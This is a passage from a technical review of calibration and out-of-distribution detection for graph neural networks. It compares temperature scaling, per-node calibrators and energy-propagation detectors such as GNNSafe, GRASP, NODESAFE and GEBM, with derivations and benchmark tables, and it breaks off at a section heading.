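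Dividing a node's logits by a positive temperature never changes which logit is largest, so predictions and accuracy stay the same. With two classes, using one temperature for all nodes also preserves their order by confidence, so it can repair calibration but cannot make confidence any better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

### Under-confidence on citation graphs

Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019) ran the first study of GNN calibration, *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, and concluded that existing correction methods were not enough. In *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that GNNs are mostly under-confident, whereas image classifiers tend to be over-confident. On four citation graphs, GCNs and GATs were right more often than their confidence implied.

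The table gives ECE in percent for models trained on 20 labelled papers per class. CoraFull is a larger version of Cora with 70 classes. CaGCN is the correction that the same paper proposes.

| Graph | GNN | Uncorrected | One temperature | CaGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.47 | 4.88 | 4.01 |
| Cora | GAT | 15.58 | 7.17 | 4.50 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 12.48 | 6.41 | 5.95 |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 15.34 | 9.16 | 5.72 |
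| PubMed | GCN | 5.86 | 5.41 | 4.05 |
| PubMed | GAT | 8.35 | 6.56 | 3.56 |
| CoraFull | GCN | 19.86 | 10.13 | 7.76 |
| CoraFull | GAT | 21.19 | 11.01 | 7.88 |

Under-confidence is common but not universal. In *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a GCN on Coauthor-Physics had an ECE of only 0.5% without correction. ECE also depends on how the model was trained, and published values for an uncorrected GCN on Cora range from 13% to 23%.

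### A separate temperature for each node

A single temperature gives the same confidence to any two nodes with the same logits. If one node's predicted class matches its neighbours' predicted classes and the other's does not, the first prediction is more likely to be right. Several methods therefore compute a temperature $T_i$ for each node.

**CaGCN** uses a second GCN that takes the logits of all nodes as input features, passes them along the links, and outputs one positive number per node. Its training loss is NLL plus a term that widens the gap between the two largest probabilities when the prediction is right and narrows it when the prediction is wrong.

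**GATS** builds the temperature from five factors that Hsu and colleagues found to go with miscalibration. These are general under-confidence, the wide spread of entropies across nodes, distance to the training nodes, a node's confidence relative to its neighbours, and agreement with the neighbours' predictions. For one attention head, the formula is

$$T_i = T_0 + \text{softplus}\Big(\omega\,\delta_i + \sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j\Big)$$

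The sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours, and softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, keeps the result positive. $T_0$ is a general level for the whole graph. $\delta_i$ is the node's confidence minus the average confidence of its neighbours, and $\omega$ is its learned weight. $\tau_j$ is computed from node $j$'s sorted logits, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger when the logits of $i$ and $j$ are similar. $\gamma_j$ is one learned value for training nodes, another for their direct neighbours, and 1 for all other nodes. GATS averages eight such heads and has 60 parameters on Cora.

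*GETS* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trains seven small GCNs, one for each combination of logits, node features and link count. For each node, a gate picks two of the seven and mixes their outputs.

**WATS** (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets each node's temperature from the graph's links instead of the logits. It takes the logarithm of each node's link count, spreads these values over several steps along the links, and uses a small network to turn the values from all steps into a temperature. Li and colleagues chose this input because nodes with few links were the most under-confident, although the size of the effect differed between graphs.

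All of these methods learn from labelled calibration nodes in the same graph as the training nodes. Hsu and colleagues used random splits that labelled 15% of the nodes and held out a third of those for calibration. Zhuang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used 20% of the nodes for training, 10% for calibration and 70% for testing. The calibration nodes are thus a fair sample of the test nodes, which is no longer true under distribution shift.

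Even without a shift, the advantage over a single temperature is uncertain on small graphs. The next table lists the ECE, in percent, that each group reported for a GCN on Cora.

| Tested by | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS | GETS | WATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | 4.88 | 4.01 | – | – | – |
| Hsu and colleagues | 3.92 | 5.29 | 3.64 | – | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 2.31 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 2.29 | – |
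| Li and colleagues | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 2.13 |

Each method did better than a single temperature in the paper that introduced it and worse in every later row. Most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so the Cora results give little reason to prefer any of these methods. The gains are more consistent on larger or denser graphs. On Amazon-Computers, a GCN's ECE was 2.65% with one temperature and 1.72% with CaGCN in Hsu and colleagues' tests, 3.29% and 1.90% in Zhuang and colleagues', and 3.88% and 2.04% in Li and colleagues'. On ogbn-arxiv, one temperature lowered ECE only from 9.90% to 9.17%, while GETS lowered it to 1.85%. A single temperature fails this way when some nodes are over-confident and others under-confident.

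Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, compared twelve calibrators on seven graphs with the same frozen GCNs and GATs. One of them is Huang's own ISTS, a linear formula with 12 parameters that sets each node's temperature from descriptors such as confidence, agreement with neighbours and distance to labelled nodes. A penalty pulls its weights towards zero, so it reverts to a single temperature unless the calibration data support varying it between nodes. ISTS stayed close to one temperature in 28 of 30 runs on CiteSeer, but used per-node temperatures in 26 of 30 on Amazon-Computers.

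Compared with a single temperature, ISTS lowered NLL by 1.8% and WATS by 1.9%, while CaGCN and GETS did worse on average. Huang used an adapted version of GETS without retuning it, which may explain part of its poor result, but GETS also has about 140,000 parameters on Cora, where the calibration set has only 134 papers. When Huang shrank the calibration sets of the citation graphs below about 100 labelled nodes, no per-node method beat a single temperature.

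### What a shift does to confidence

None of these comparisons changes the distribution between calibration and test. Bahi works out the effect of such a change in the idealised two-class graph with homophily $h$ and class averages $+r$ and $-r$, now with classes of equal size and noise of variance $v$ in the features. A linear GNN averages the features of a node's $d$ neighbours and multiplies the average by a number $a$ to get a logit $t$. The predicted class is the sign of $t$, and the confidence is $\sigma(|t|)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

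For a node of the positive class, the neighbours' average has the expected value $(2h-1)r$, as before. Its variance is

$$\frac{4h(1-h)\,r^2 + v}{d}$$

With many neighbours, the average is roughly normally distributed, and so is the logit, with mean $m = a(2h-1)r$ and variance $s^2 = a^2\,(4h(1-h)r^2 + v)/d$. The first term in the variance comes from the random mix of classes among the neighbours, and the second from the noise in their features. For a node of the negative class, the mean is $-m$ and the variance is the same.

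For a positive logit $t$, the prediction is right if the node belongs to the positive class. Since the classes are equally common, the odds of that are the ratio of the two normal densities at $t$:

$$\frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}} = e^{2mt/s^2}$$

So the model's confidence is $\sigma(t)$, while its probability of being right is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where $\kappa = 2m/s^2$. Bahi calls $\kappa$ the calibration slope. The model is calibrated at $\kappa = 1$, over-confident below 1, and under-confident above 1. Temperature scaling changes the confidence to $\sigma(t/T)$, which equals the accuracy for every $t$ when $T = 1/\kappa$.

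Suppose that the model is calibrated on the training graph, which has homophily $h_s$. That fixes $a$, because $\kappa$ must equal 1 there. On a test graph with homophily $h_t$ and the same number of links per node, most terms cancel:

$$\kappa = \frac{2h_t-1}{2h_s-1}\cdot\frac{1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho}{1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r^2}{v}$$

Take $r = v = 1$, so $\rho = 1$, and let homophily fall from 0.8 to 0.65. The signal $2h-1$ halves from 0.6 to 0.3. The variance term rises from 1.64 to 1.91. The slope is then $0.5 \times 1.64/1.91 \approx 0.43$, and the best temperature is about 2.3. A confidence of 90% corresponds to $t = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so the accuracy at that confidence is $\sigma(0.43 \times 2.20) \approx 72\%$. The same calculation for other values of $h_t$ gives:

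| Test homophily | $\kappa$ | Best temperature | Accuracy at 60% confidence | at 90% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 66% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 2.33 | 54% | 72% | 88% |
| 0.55 | 0.14 | 7.28 | 51% | 57% | 65% |

Below a homophily of 0.5, $\kappa$ is negative and the more confident predictions are more often wrong. No positive temperature can repair that.

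Noisier features leave the mean of the logit unchanged and raise its variance, so $\kappa$ can only fall. This always pushes the model towards over-confidence, whereas a change in homophily can also cause under-confidence. If the variance of the feature noise doubles while homophily stays at 0.8, $\kappa$ is $1.64/2.64 \approx 0.62$, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

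In simulations with homophily of 0.8 in training and 0.55 to 0.9 in testing, the measured slopes matched the formula. ECE rose from 0.4% to 25% as homophily moved away from 0.8, and the predicted temperature reduced it to 2% or less. Over a wider grid of settings, the correlation between predicted and best temperatures was 0.99.

### When one temperature is enough

If every node has the same $\kappa$, the temperature $1/\kappa$ makes the confidence equal to the true probability of being right for every node. Any set of temperatures that differs from $1/\kappa$ for some share of the nodes then has a higher expected NLL. Under a uniform shift, a more flexible calibrator therefore cannot beat a single temperature, and its extra flexibility can only fit noise in the calibration set. Bahi shows that, with several classes, a change in homophily multiplies the average signal by the same factor in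 every class direction, as a temperature does, and simulations with three to five classes are consistent with this.

The number of links, $d$, cancels from the formula only because it is the same for all nodes and in both graphs. Before cancelling, $\kappa$ is proportional to $d$, so a paper with 20 links would have twice the slope of one with 10 and would need half the temperature. If test papers had twice as many links as training papers, the slope in the example would be 0.86 instead of 0.43. Degree varies widely within real citation graphs, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that low-degree and high-degree nodes have different calibration errors.

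Homophily also varies within a graph. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, analyse a similar random graph but let each node have its own local homophily $h$, the share of its neighbours in its own class. With $K$ classes and $d$ neighbours, they find that the best temperature is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+d\,\tilde h}, \qquad \tilde h = \frac{Kh-1}{K-1}$$

where $\tilde h$ is zero if the neighbours' classes are random. Take seven classes and ten neighbours. If all the neighbours share the node's class, $\tilde h = 1$ and the denominator is 11. If half of them do, $\tilde h \approx 0.42$ and the denominator is about 5.2, so the second node needs about 2.1 times the temperature of the first. Tae and colleagues turn this into a calibrator, also called HoTS, which estimates local homophily with an extra GCN. Across 18 datasets it had a mean ECE of 4.79%, the lowest of the methods they compared.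 In Huang's comparison it was consistently better than ISTS on Cora and Coauthor-CS with a GCN, and consistently worse on PubMed and Amazon-Computers.

The two theories are consistent. Bahi's result covers a shift that affects all nodes equally, and Tae and colleagues' result covers nodes whose surroundings differ. Real shifts usually combine the two. For example, papers in a new field may cite more widely, which lowers every node's homophily a little, while the few papers that bridge two fields lose most of theirs.

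Over-confidence also varies with distance from the labelled nodes. On Amazon-Computers and Amazon-Photo, Huang found that nodes three or more links away from any labelled node were still 16 to 27 percentage points over-confident after temperature scaling. ISTS reduced this gap to 8 to 18 points. A single temperature would probably also leave many OOD nodes over-confident in Bazhenov and colleagues' locality split, which places those nodes far from the training nodes.

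### STAC: setting the temperature without labels

Temperature scaling needs labels from the test distribution, and after a shift there are usually none. Bahi's theory reduces the problem to one unknown number, because the best temperature follows from the model's accuracy on the new graph. The method STAC estimates that accuracy from unlabelled data and works in four steps:

1. Take a confidence threshold from the training graph and count the share of test nodes above it. This gives one estimate of accuracy.
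2. Run the frozen model six to ten times with small random changes to features and links. One minus the average disagreement between runs gives another.
3. Keep the lower of the two estimates.
4. Choose the temperature at which the model's average confidence equals that estimate.

On synthetic graphs with noisier test features, a two-layer GCN's accuracy fell to 61% and its ECE was 20.3%. The temperature from the training graph reduced ECE to 19.1%, STAC reduced it to 10.0%, and a temperature fitted with the test labels reduced it to 2.4%.

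Bahi then tested five real graphs, none of them a citation graph, with noise added to the test features. *Tolokers* links crowd workers and *questions* links users of a question-and-answer site, so these two are the closest to social networks. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Graph | Homophily | Classes | Uncorrected | Temperature from training graph | STAC | Temperature from test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
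| roman-empire | 0.05 | 18 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 2 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 2 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| questions | 0.84 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

STAC was worse than no correction on all five graphs because its accuracy estimates were wrong. On amazon-ratings, it estimated 81% accuracy when the true accuracy was 38%, then raised the average confidence to about 81%. The 43-point gap between confidence and true accuracy is almost exactly the ECE in the table. Bahi reports this failure and names accuracy estimation without labels as the main unsolved problem.

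The old temperature did better than Bahi's argument would lead one to expect. It lowered ECE on four of the five graphs and raised it on roman-empire. The difference probably depends on whether the model was over-confident or under-confident before the shift. On roman-empire the model was 7 points under-confident before the added noise and 57 points over-confident at the strongest noise. A temperature that corrects under-confidence raises every confidence, which makes later over-confidence worse. On minesweeper the model was already 7 points over-confident before the shift, so the old temperature lowered its confidence, which was still the right correction afterward.

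On citation graphs, uncorrected GNNs are usually under-confident. Correcting them on validation nodes raises their confidence, so a shift that lowers accuracy harms their calibration more than it would have without the correction. A mild shift could even improve an uncorrected model's calibration by lowering its accuracy toward its confidence.

A single temperature fitted with test labels kept ECE at 2.4% or lower on every graph, including those with several classes and low homophily. ECE stayed at 3% or lower when Bahi rewired part of the links instead of adding noise. This supports the idea that one temperature can be enough. But errors can cancel out in ECE, so some groups of nodes may still be badly calibrated.

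### Limits of the linear model

The formula for $\kappa$ assumes two classes, normally distributed features, many neighbours, one fixed homophily, and a classifier that is calibrated on the training graph and points in the best possible direction. Bahi found it accurate to within a few percent at about 20 neighbours, but Cora has only about four links per paper.

The linear model also leaves out the node's own features, which a GCN includes through its self-link. These features always carry the right class signal, so they reduce the effect of lower homophily. Bahi derives a version that includes them. With four neighbours and the same drop from 0.8 to 0.65, it gives $\kappa \approx 0.57$ instead of 0.43, and an accuracy of 78% instead of 72% at 90% confidence. The normal approximation is rough with so few neighbours, so these figures show the direction of the effect more reliably than its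 size.

In the experiments on real graphs, Bahi averaged the features over several steps along the links and applied logistic regression, instead of using an ordinary GCN or GAT. This method stays close to the linear theory. For deep, nonlinear GNNs, Bahi expects the formula to hold only qualitatively.

### Per-node calibrators under shift

According to Bahi, the papers that introduced CaGCN, GATS, GETS and WATS all evaluated each method on the distribution it was fitted to. The methods' behavior on shifted citation or social graphs must therefore mostly be inferred from their inputs.

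WATS sets each node's temperature from the links alone, so if only the features shift, the temperatures stay the same, however unreliable the predictions become. CaGCN and GATS use the logits, so their temperatures do change, but they follow a rule learned on data where large logits indicated reliable predictions. GATS also loses one of its five factors on an entirely new graph, because no node there is a training node or a neighbour of one.

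Bahi ran one direct test of per-node temperatures. A random half of the test nodes received a strong change to their features, so no single $\kappa$ fitted the whole graph. An extra stage of STAC adjusted each node's temperature using signals such as agreement with neighbours, number of links, and how much the prediction changed under small perturbations. This improved the ranking of wrong against right predictions only marginally, and a version without the structural signals did about as well. In theory, per-node temperatures should help here, so the signals may not have identified the affected nodes. The test also used a synthetic graph, and the stage learned its weights without labels.

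Huang's test is further from citation graphs but had a better result. It used point clouds of objects, such as mugs, with each point linked to its ten nearest neighbours. Huang fitted the calibrators on clean objects and applied them to objects with jittered or missing points. ISTS had a lower NLL and Brier score than a single temperature and CaGCN under every kind of damage, though most of the gain came from two of the three networks. Huang did not compare ISTS with GATS, GETS or HoTS. Even on clean objects, the gain over a single temperature was small, with an NLL of 0.1680 for ISTS and 0.1683 for the single temperature.

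Methods that change training have been tested more under shift. One such method, G-ΔUQ, estimates epistemic uncertainty. According to Bahi, it improved ECE on shifted graphs compared with temperature scaling, but it requires retraining the GNN.

If someone can label a few dozen nodes from the new distribution, a simpler option is to fit one temperature to them. Bahi's results with test labels suggest that this would remove most of the average error, and Huang's results with small calibration sets suggest that a per-node method would need at least 100 labels to do better.

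## Energy scores and spreading them along edges

Fitting a temperature after a shift requires labels from the new distribution. OOD detection needs only a score that ranks unfamiliar nodes above familiar ones, and any trained classifier already provides two candidates.

### Softmax confidence and energy

Both scores come from a node's logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, one for each of $C$ classes:

$$\text{MSP} = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}, \qquad E = -\ln \sum_{c} e^{z_c}$$

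The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the model's ordinary confidence. A low MSP or a high energy $E$ marks a node as suspect. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same MSP as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their energies are −2.41 and −12.41, because energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The two scores are related by $E = \ln \text{MSP} - z_{\max}$.

One can treat $e^{-E(x)}$ as proportional to the probability density of the input $x$, so that typical inputs have low energy. But ordinary training fits only the probability of a label given the input, not the probability of the input itself, so it doesn't guarantee that the logits will give typical inputs low energy.

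### GNNSafe: averaging energies over neighbours

Wu and colleagues built GNNSafe on the energy score. They train a GCN in the usual way, compute every node's energy, and then mix each energy with the mean energy of the node's neighbours:

$$E^{(k)} = \alpha\,E^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,D^{-1}A\,E^{(k-1)}$$

Here $E^{(k)}$ is the vector of all node energies after $k$ steps, and $D^{-1}A$ averages over neighbours. The defaults are $K = 2$ steps and $\alpha = 0.5$. A node is classified as OOD if its final energy exceeds a threshold. The procedure requires no extra training and works with any GNN that outputs logits.

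The table shows a single step with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold of −2.

| Node | Own energy | Neighbours' mean | After one step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, among OOD neighbours | −1 | −1 | −1 | flagged, correctly |
| OOD, among ID neighbours | −1 | −5 | −3 | accepted, wrongly |
| ID with an unlucky score, among ID neighbours | −1 | −5 | −3 | accepted, correctly |

The last two rows contain the same numbers, so no choice of $\alpha$ or threshold can separate the two nodes after propagation. The same step that corrects the false alarm on the ID node also makes the OOD node look ID. If the OOD node's neighbours stay near −5 because they have many ID neighbours of their own, a second step lowers its energy from −3 to −4, making it even harder to detect.

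### What the propositions prove

Wu and colleagues support the method with two propositions. One is that gradient descent on the classification loss will "overall decrease" the energy of in-distribution nodes. To see how far this goes, suppose a small training step of size $\eta$ acted directly on one node's logits. With $p_c$ the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y$ the true class, the energy would change by

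$$\Delta E \approx -\eta\Big(p_y(1-p_y) - \sum_{c \neq y} p_c^2\Big)$$

If the true class has more than half the probability, the bracket is positive and the energy falls. If the model gives the true class 0.1 and one wrong class 0.9, the bracket is $0.09 - 0.81 = -0.72$ and the energy rises. So the trend holds for nodes that the model classifies correctly, and it applies only to labelled nodes. The model uses the same weights for all nodes, so a step that lowers the energy of a training paper may lower the energy of an OOD paper just as much.

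The other proposition is that a propagation step moves a node's energy towards its neighbours' mean, which is true of any weighted average. Whether that is the right direction depends on whether the neighbours come from the same population as the node. Wu and colleagues assume they do, arguing that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions.

### Where propagation helped in 2023

The table gives AUROC in percent, without any outlier examples in training. The last column is the gain from propagation, GNNSafe minus energy.

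| Shift | Softmax (MSP) | Energy | GNNSafe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, other regions | 33.6 | 51.2 | 66.8 | +15.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv, later years | 63.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 | +6.9 |
| Cora, random graph | 70.9 | 71.7 | 87.5 | +15.8 |
| Cora, mixed features | 85.4 | 86.2 | 93.4 | +7.3 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | +1.4 |
| Amazon-Photo, random graph | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | +1.1 |
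| Amazon-Photo, mixed features | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.6 | +0.7 |
| Amazon-Photo, left-out classes | 94.0 | 93.8 | 97.4 | +3.5 |
| Coauthor-CS, random graph | 95.3 | 96.2 | 99.6 | +3.4 |
| Coauthor-CS, mixed features | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.6 | +1.8 |
| Coauthor-CS, left-out classes | 94.9 | 95.9 | 97.2 | +1.4 |

Replacing softmax scores with energy scores changed AUROC by less than one point on every dataset except Twitch. Most of GNNSafe's advantage therefore comes from averaging the energies along edges. On Cora, even a network that ignores links when it classifies became competitive once Wu and colleagues averaged its energies this way.

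Twitch and the random graphs are easier tests for propagation because their OOD nodes form a separate graph, with no links to the ID nodes. Averaging smooths out the noise within each group without mixing the two, so a small difference between the group averages becomes easier to see. This probably explains how propagation could raise a near-useless 51% on Twitch to 67%. The test then comes close to comparing two whole regions, which is easier than spotting one unusual user among ordinary ones. Nodes from left-out classes do link to ID nodes, and on Cora the gain in that setting was small.

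A higher AUROC didn't always make the detector usable, either. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID nodes, GNNSafe missed 76% of the OOD users on Twitch and 87% of the later papers on ogbn-arxiv.

*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) tests propagation on a newer model by scoring the same trained networks with and without it. Propagation raised AUROC in nine of the same eleven settings, including gains of 18.2 points on Twitch, 14.5 on Cora's random graph and 7.3 on ogbn-arxiv. It lowered AUROC by 6.7 points on Cora's left-out classes but raised it by 0.9 points on that test for a second version of the model, so its effect there depends on the network as well as the graph.

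Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps $K$ from 1 to 64 in a version of GNNSafe trained with outlier examples. AUROC rose at first and then fell, because too much averaging made all the energies alike.

### When links cross the boundary: GRASP

A simple model shows how many cross-links propagation can tolerate. Suppose ID and OOD energies follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the two averages lie one standard deviation apart. AUROC is then 76%. Now give every node four neighbours with independent errors, and let a share $q$ of them belong to the other group. One step with $\alpha = 0.5$ shrinks the gap between the averages to $1-q$ of its size, and shrinks the spread to a little over half. The resulting AUROC is approximately:

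| Share of neighbours from the other group | 0% | 10% | 25% | 43% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC after one step | 90% | 87% | 82% | 76% | 73% | 62% |

Propagation helps until about 43% of neighbours are from the other group, and hurts beyond that. Gains in practice should be smaller, because message passing has already mixed the neighbours' representations, so their errors are no longer independent.

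Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a condition of this kind. They call links within a group (ID to ID, or OOD to OOD) intra-edges, with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$, and links between groups inter-edges, with probability $\eta_{\text{inter}}$. With $N_s$ test nodes in each group, they require

$$\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}} > \frac{1}{N_s}$$

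Multiplying by $N_s$ shows that the condition requires a node, on average, to have at least one more link to its own group than to the other. When this holds, propagation is very likely to preserve or widen the gap between the groups' average scores. The theorem sums neighbours' scores instead of averaging them, and it covers only the gap, not the spread of the scores, so it does not directly guarantee a better AUROC.

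For propagation to help, the raw scores must also rank the groups correctly on average. If they don't, propagation among nodes in the same group makes the wrong ranking more consistent.

Their remedy, GRASP, adds links between nodes that are certainly ID, namely training nodes:

1. Take the most confident test nodes as probably ID and the least confident as probably OOD, using MSP.
2. For each training node, divide its number of links to the first set by one plus its number of links to the second.
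3. Keep the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios, and link every pair of them.
4. Propagate the MSP scores eight times over the enlarged graph.

After step 3, a test node linked to one of the chosen training nodes receives a share of all the chosen nodes' scores, which are usually high, within two steps of spreading. Ma and colleagues prove that this widens the gap if the chosen nodes have more links to ID test nodes than to OOD ones.

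They compared detectors on ten graphs with a GCN. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Graph | Homophilic | Softmax (MSP) | Energy | GNNSafe | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | yes | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| Amazon-Photo | yes | 89.3 | 90.3 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| Coauthor-CS | yes | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
| Reddit2 | yes | 46.6 | 44.1 | 32.0 | 98.5 |
| ogbn-products | yes | 70.2 | 68.1 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
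| Chameleon | no | 58.0 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 76.9 |
| Squirrel | no | 48.5 | 45.1 | 35.9 | 61.1 |
| arxiv-year | no | 47.2 | 51.4 | 35.3 | 81.2 |
| snap-patents | no | 47.0 | 46.0 | 27.4 | 72.1 |
| wiki | no | 54.7 | 29.0 | 60.3 | 78.0 |

GNNSafe did worse than unpropagated energy on five of the ten graphs. Four of these are heterophilic, where this is expected because edges tend to link nodes of different classes and the OOD nodes come from different classes than the in-distribution nodes. The fifth, Reddit2, is a homophilic graph with about 230,000 nodes that fits the overlooked condition. Raw energy scored 44% on it, already below chance, and propagation lowered that to 32%.

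GRASP's 98.5% on Reddit2 probably comes mostly from the added links, which favor test nodes close to known ID nodes, since its MSP scores rank nodes slightly worse than a coin flip. Ma and colleagues' ablation suggests the same for Cora, where linking the recommended half of the training nodes gave 93.5%, a random half 90.2%, and the worst half 88.8%. The choice mattered far more on Chameleon, where the corresponding results were 76.9%, 65.3%, and 54.6%. Adding links among the test nodes in step 1 instead, based on MSP alone, gave only 59.2% on Cora because wrong guesses about those nodes reinforce each other.

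### Extreme energies: NODESAFE

Propagation can fail even without cross-links if a few energies are extreme. For example, an OOD node at −1 might have four OOD neighbours, three at −1 and one at −25. The neighbours' mean is −7, and after one step the node is at −4, below the threshold of −2.

Energies can reach such values because the training loss does not restrain them. Adding the same constant $s$ to all of a node's logits leaves its probabilities and its loss unchanged, but lowers its energy by $s$. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, call this logit shift. Their method, NODESAFE, adds two terms to the training loss:

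$$L_{\text{bound}} = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\lVert z \rVert\big)}{\text{mean}\,\lVert z \rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\sum_c z_c\big)}{\text{mean}\,\sum_c z_c}$$

$\lVert z \rVert$ is the length of a node's logit vector. The first term pushes all nodes towards logit vectors of similar length. The second pushes them towards similar logit sums, since adding the same constant to all of a node's logits would change that node's sum.

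Yang and colleagues argue that if every logit vector has length $M$, the negative energy must lie between $\ln C - M/\sqrt{C}$ and $\ln C + M/\sqrt{C}$. Only the lower limit is correct. For seven classes and $M = 10$, the upper limit is 5.7, but logits of 10 for one class and 0 for the rest give a negative energy of 10.0. The negative energy never exceeds the largest logit plus $\ln C$, so the method's rationale still holds with a looser bound.

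In Wu and colleagues' set-up, AUROC on Twitch rose from 66.8% for GNNSafe to 90.0%, and the share of OOD users missed when 95% of ID users are accepted fell from 76% to 47%. AUROC also rose from 87.5% to 94.1% on Cora's random graph and from 79.8% to 88.4% on CiteSeer's. With left-out classes as the OOD data, it rose less, from 92.8% to 93.8% on Cora and from 90.0% to 91.7% on CiteSeer. On ogbn-arxiv, AUROC rose only 1.4 points, to 72.4%, and classification accuracy on ID papers fell from 53.4% to 51.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that old and new papers have similar average energies, so narrowing the spread would not help much.

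For the random-graph shift, the PubMed AUROC values listed for GNNSafe and its version with outlier training, 87.52% and 90.62%, are identical to those for Cora, so someone may have copied them from the wrong column.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from $L_{\text{bound}}$. With that term alone, AUROC on Twitch was 86.2%. With $L_{\text{uniform}}$ alone, AUROC was 65.4% on Twitch, slightly below GNNSafe, and averaged 69.3% over the three shifts on Cora, far below GNNSafe's 91.3%. LogitNorm, an existing technique that forces the logits to a constant length during training, also did poorly on Twitch, at 57.5%. Unlike GNNSafe and GRASP, NODESAFE requires retraining the network.

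*Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem in the network's internal representations. Energy depends on both the length and the direction of a node's embedding, and energy-based detection systematically misclassifies OOD nodes with long embeddings as in-distribution.

### Energies at three scales: GEBM

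GNNSafe replaces a node's own energy with a smoothed one, which is how an isolated OOD node gets lost. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, keep several energies side by side instead. Their method, GEBM, runs the trained GNN with all links removed, so that each node's logits depend only on its own features. It then computes three energies, where $P$ stands for repeated averaging along the links:

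$$E_I = -\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}, \qquad E_L = -\ln\sum_c e^{P(z_c)}, \qquad E_G = -P\Big(\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}\Big)$$

The independent energy $E_I$ does not use the graph. The group energy $E_G$ computes each node's energy and then averages the energies, as GNNSafe does, so it is sensitive to whole clusters of unusual nodes. The local energy $E_L$ averages the logits before computing the energy, so it is sensitive to neighbours with conflicting logits.

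Suppose, for example, that a node has two neighbours with logits (6, 0) and (0, 6), and that $P$ takes their mean. Each neighbour is confident, with an energy of about −6.0, so the group energy is also about −6.0 and does not reveal that they disagree. The mean logits are (3, 3), which give a higher local energy of about −3.7. If the neighbours agreed, both energies would be about −6.0.

GEBM combines the three energies with a soft maximum, $\ln(e^{E_I} + e^{E_L} + e^{E_G})$, so one high energy is enough to flag a node. The OOD node from the first table, with an energy of −1 of its own and neighbours at −5, gets about −0.96 and stays above the threshold of −2. The ID node whose score is high by chance has the same energies, so it is flagged too. GEBM therefore catches the isolated OOD node but brings back the false alarm that GNNSafe had removed. Whether that is better overall depends on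 how noisy the raw energies are.

Its other change addresses inputs far from the training data. The last layer computes logits as a linear function of the node's representation. Moving far enough in almost any direction makes some logit huge and the energy very low, as probably happened with the noisy CoraML papers in Stadler and colleagues' test. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that, for any such linear layer, the density defined by the energies has an infinite total and so is not a density at all. Their repair adds a penalty to the energy of each class:

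$$\hat{E}(x, c) = -z_c - \gamma \ln \mathcal{N}\big(h(x) \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the node's representation, $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal density fitted to the training nodes of class $c$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the logit grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty eventually exceeds the logit. For example, in one dimension, with a logit of $3r$ at distance $r$, a standard normal density and $\gamma = 1$, the penalised energy is about −3.1 at $r = 2$. At $r = 10$ it is about +20.9, while the plain energy is −30.

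The proof covers nodes whose representations lie far from the training data. A network may still give an unfamiliar paper a representation close to those of familiar papers, and the penalty would then have no effect.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues report that GEBM gave the best separation on six of the seven kinds of anomaly they tested, and the best average rank on every graph. GEBM needs no retraining, but they note that it assumes homophily. On a heterophilic graph, normal nodes have contradictory neighbours and would get high energies.

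### Medians and selective links: RAGNOR and EDBD

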